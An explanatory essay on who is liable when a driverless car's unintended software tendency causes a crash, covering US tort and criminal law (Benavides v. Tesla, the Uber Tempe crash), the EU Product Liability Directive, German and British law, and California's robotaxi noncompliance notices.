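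The car that injured Mia has the same shortcut as every other car in its fleet, so the company would argue that it matched its design. But her lawyer might find a written requirement that cars never move into occupied space. If that requirement is the intended design, the software departs from it, and the company is liable even if it could not have known about the shortcut. It could then be easier to sue over an unintended tendency than over one that somebody chose. Courts have not settled whether this argument works for learned software. They have reason to be cautious, because a requirement as general as "drive safely" would make nearly every instance of bad driving a manufacturing defect.

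If the court treats the shortcut as part of the design, it will probably use one of two tests. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in normal or foreseeable use. Most people expect a car not to drive into a trailer in plain view, so Mia has a strong case. California's courts reserve this test for matters that people can judge from everyday experience. A jury could apply it to a crash with a trailer in daylight, but probably not to the question of how soon a lidar should identify a dark object 80 metres away.

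Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. In many states, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Mia's lawyer could suggest a rule that stops the car from moving while lidar detects a solid object in its path. The company might reply that its cars would then stop for drifting plastic bags and risk being hit from behind.

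The *Restatement* limits the risk-utility test to foreseeable risks, which makes it similar to a negligence test. California law is more favourable to injured people. Once they show that the design caused the harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, and the jury may judge the design in hindsight.

Robotaxis create a further difficulty because American strict liability developed around companies that sell products. A company that owns its fleet sells rides, which a court might treat as a service not covered by strict liability. Mia's family might then have to prove negligence, or sue the firm that supplied the vehicle or its parts.

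### Punitive damages and *Benavides v. Tesla*

In Florida, a court can award punitive damages only if there is clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Gross negligence means conduct so careless that it amounts to a conscious disregard for other people's safety. Releasing software with a shortcut that nobody knew about would not normally qualify. But if engineers had reported three near misses with trailers in March, and a manager had released the software unchanged in April, the shortcut would be a tolerated side effect, and the engineers' reports would be the main evidence for punitive damages.

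A Florida jury awarded such damages against Tesla in August 2025. The case concerned Autopilot, a system that a human must supervise, so the car was not an autonomous vehicle. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for his phone (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had been standing beside their parked SUV.

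The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla's 33% share of the fault is a poor guide to how a jury would divide fault after a driverless crash. McGee had a duty to watch the road, while a robotaxi passenger has none. The dispute was also largely about Tesla's own choices, such as where drivers could use Autopilot and how the company described it. The verdict therefore does not show how a jury would treat a tendency that nobody at the company knew about.

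In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. Tesla blames the recklessness of the driver, McGee, and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee had a false impression of Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

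The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $128 million based on Tesla's share. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

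### Criminal liability and the Uber crash

Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and takes it without good reason. Criminal negligence does not require knowing of the risk, but the failure to notice it must be much worse than ordinary carelessness. Prosecutors also have to connect the offence to a particular person, or to people whose conduct counts as the company's. In Mia's case, prosecutors would probably have nobody to charge unless staff had ignored warnings or hardly tested the cars.

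The Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how hard it can be to hold a company criminally liable. The test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the NTSB's final report, the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 100 metres away. The software's design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. There is no sign that anyone at Uber intended these failures.

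Other parts of the car's response were deliberate. Uber had programmed a one-second delay between detecting an emergency and responding to it, so that false alarms would not cause sudden braking. It had also programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could not prevent the collision, even though hard braking could have reduced the speed of impact. The delay began 1.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber relied on the safety driver to intervene, and a few months earlier it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

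The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

In March 2019 the prosecutor Sheila Polk announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, without giving detailed reasons. One difficulty may have been that Arizona generally holds a company liable for a serious crime only if its senior people authorised or recklessly tolerated it. Uber's design decisions were spread across many people, while a video showed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, looking down. Vasquez was the only person charged, and in 2023 pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised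 probation.

Cruise did receive a criminal penalty, but for its false report to regulators, not for how its car drove.

The table shows how much knowledge would matter if Mia's crash had happened in the United States.

| Rule | Nobody knew of the tendency | A manager knew and released the software anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Liable if reasonable testing would have included trailers | Very probably liable |
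| Strict liability, consumer-expectation test | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Strict liability, risk-utility test | Liable if a safer design was practical and, in many states, the risk was foreseeable | Liable if a safer design was practical |
| Punitive damages | Very unlikely | Possible |
| Criminal liability | Very unlikely | Possible, depending on the warnings and who received them |

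Courts have rarely tested these rules in driverless car cases, because companies often settle. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Cruise settled with the woman its car had dragged, and Fortune reported the amount as between $8 million and $12 million. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have given a final judgment on whether an unintended tendency in a driverless car was a defect.

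Congress does not appear to have settled the question either. The federal vehicle safety statute covers safety standards and recalls but allows ordinary lawsuits under state law. No federal law on automated driving appears to have replaced those state rules in 2026.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles several of these questions in favour of injured people. It replaces a 1985 directive and, as corrected in May 2026, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and a company that makes a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. A robotaxi company that builds its own system therefore cannot avoid liability by selling only rides.

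A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. Under the preamble, published by the Council of the European Union, a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. It cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect in a warning. Once someone has proved that one product is defective, a court may also find others from the same production series defective without separate proof, which could matter a great deal for a fleet of identical cars.

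Mia's family would have to prove the defect and its link to her injury, but not that the company was careless. The company would hold most of the evidence. If the family presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including documents it would have to compile specially. The court would have to limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and could protect trade secrets.

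The court must presume a defect in any of these situations, unless the company proves otherwise:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence when required.
- The car breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes failing to have equipment for recording data that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction causes the harm in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove, and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

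The rule on complexity could decide many cases about end-to-end networks, since even their engineers may be unable to explain why a car took a certain path. Under it, the family could show that the car moved into a visible trailer without having to identify which numbers in the network caused the move.

For software that the manufacturer controls, the directive also removes the defence that a defect arose after the car entered service, if an update caused the defect or the manufacturer failed to supply an update needed for safety. The defence would therefore not cover a fault like the one in Waymo's August 2025 release, even if the car had been safe when new. An older car can also come under the new rules if an update or continuous learning substantially modifies it, starting from the date of that change.

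### When nobody could have discovered the defect

A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case about the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice treated this as an objective standard, based on the most advanced accessible knowledge rather than what the individual company knew. The robotaxi company's defence would probably fail in Mia's case, because an ordinary test with a bicycle trailer could have exposed the shortcut.

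The defence is more plausible for a fault that requires six unusual conditions at once. The company would argue that no feasible test programme could have covered every such combination. An injured person could reply that engineers knew how to test this combination but had not selected it, so the obstacle was time and money, not a lack of scientific knowledge. The defence could cover many unintended biases if courts accept the company's argument, but will cover very few if they accept the reply.

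Companies that keep updating their cars may also find the defence harder to use, because the directive refers to knowledge available while the product remains under the manufacturer's control. If researchers publish, a year after the car enters service, a test that would reveal the fault, the company may no longer be able to claim that the fault was undiscoverable.

National laws will differ on this. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) report that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, as the directive allows. Finland and Sweden also proposed removing the word "excessive" from the rule on complexity, which would make the rule easier for injured people to use. It is less clear that the directive allows this change.

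Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. By September, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Lanphear and colleagues, and Germany published its law in October. Other countries were far behind. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) noted that Ireland had not yet published a draft, although its government expected to meet the deadline. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the old national law, because one private party cannot normally sue another under a directive itself.

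The directive also treats shared fault differently from the Florida verdict, under which Tesla had to pay only its third of the compensation. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a third party, such as an inattentive driver, also helped cause the harm. On similar facts, a European court that found a defect could order the manufacturer to pay all the compensation.

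The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so discrimination caused by an unintended bias does not by itself give anyone a claim under it. If a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users more often than other people, the wheelchair users cannot claim compensation under the directive for the extra risk until it leads to a kind of harm the directive covers. Other laws may help them sooner.

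### Germany

A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order third parties, such as software suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence, which goes further than the directive requires. An expert can examine source code or training data in a separate procedure, where the other side has access only through its lawyers. A supplier that refuses to cooperate may face penalties, but the court does not presume a defect, because that presumption applies only to the defendant.

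An injured person in Germany often does not need to prove a defect. Under the Road Traffic Act, a vehicle's keeper, roughly the person or company that runs it for their own purposes, is liable for injuries it causes even if nobody was at fault, with exceptions such as force majeure. For automated driving, the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is limited to €10 million per accident, twice the usual amount. Mia's family could therefore claim against the robotaxi company as keeper of the car that hit the trailer, whatever the company knew and whether or not the software was defective.

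Since 2021, German law has also required driverless cars to have a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the car remotely. But an injured person can claim from the keeper without showing that the supervisor made a mistake.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* separates responsibility for driving from the person sitting in the car, but much of it has yet to take effect. The Act defines a "user-in-charge" as someone who is in a position to control an authorised automated vehicle but is not doing so while its automated feature is on. With some exceptions, this person does not commit an offence if the car drives badly.

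Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes this as moving criminal liability from the user to the entity. But when the vehicle drives badly, the entity mainly faces regulatory sanctions, such as fines or the loss of its authorisation, and is not automatically guilty of careless driving. Knowledge matters more for the Act's separate offences of withholding safety information or giving false safety information.

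Insurers compensate injured people under a 2018 law and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The government will also be able to order the entity to make amends if it breaches its regulatory duties, according to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. This applies even if road users suffered only "inconvenience" or "annoyance". A driver stuck behind a robotaxi for an hour might therefore get some redress, which product liability would not normally provide.

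The published text of the Act still marks the protection for users as prospective, so it is not yet in force. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Restrictions on marketing a vehicle as automated begin on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*).

Britain may also change its product liability law. In October 2026 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date of the Commission's final report. Northern Ireland must adopt the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, but Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reported no significant progress there by September.

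### Traffic violations in California

Police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo after an illegal U-turn in 2025 but could not issue a ticket. California's existing traffic citations applied to a licensed human driver, as the state's Department of Motor Vehicles explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, as the department considers it responsible for correcting the behaviour.

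An officer can leave a notice of noncompliance in the car or send it to the company. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the company 72 hours to forward it to the department, or 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving put others at risk. The officer only needs to have seen an alleged violation, so it doesn't matter whether the company intended the behaviour or knew about it.

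A notice leads to a review by the department. If the company cannot correct the problem, the department can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). That could cost the operator of a large fleet far more than a traffic fine. The department used its power over permits in November, when it barred Waymo from California's freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

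But a notice depends on an officer seeing the violation. A car that passes cyclists slightly too closely on thousands of trips may never receive one, and separate notices may not reveal the pattern.

### Does strict liability close the gap or deter useful technology?

Strict liability can close much of the gap in compensation, because an injured person can receive money even if nobody was careless. The European Union calls it the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly. Unlike Mia's family, a robotaxi company can spread the cost of a crash over millions of rides, and it is also better placed to prevent the next one. But strict liability does not settle whether anybody deserved blame.

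Some business groups argue that too much liability will keep useful products off the road. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) opposes a legal duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports the groups' warning that the verdict could stifle innovation. An association of lawyers who represent injured people replies that liability encourages companies to build safer products (*Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley, 2026).

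Germany had a similar debate. At a hearing described in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), a business representative warned that the new product liability law could raise prices and harm Germany's competitiveness. A consumer group thought the law did not go far enough and wanted injured people to have a right to evidence before filing a lawsuit.

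Rare, very large awards may deter companies more than ordinary compensation does. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and has injury crashes at Waymo's published rate of 0.67 per million miles, or 134 a year. If the company paid an average of $100,000 per crash, regardless of fault, it would pay $13.4 million, or about 7 cents a mile, which it could probably afford. One award as large as the Tesla verdict would add about $1.20 a mile that year. This comparison depends on the $100,000 average, which is an assumption.

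A remaining worry is that ordinary liability could make a robotaxi company pay a larger share of the cost of its crashes than human drivers pay of theirs, even if its cars are safer. By Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had about 620 more injury crashes over the same distance, but nobody pays the company for preventing them. Human drivers usually pay only for crashes they are at fault for, often up to a low insurance limit. Lawmakers could reduce this imbalance by making human drivers cover more of the harm they cause. Germany's keeper rule already applies to both human-driven and self-driving cars.

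Punishing companies for what they knew can also discourage them from looking for faults, because engineers' reports of rare failures may help a lawyer prove that the company knew of the danger. Under strict liability, a company pays for a crash whether or not it looked for the fault, so it has more reason to look and to prevent the crash. Courts could strengthen that incentive by treating a deliberate failure to test as seriously as a decision to ignore test results.
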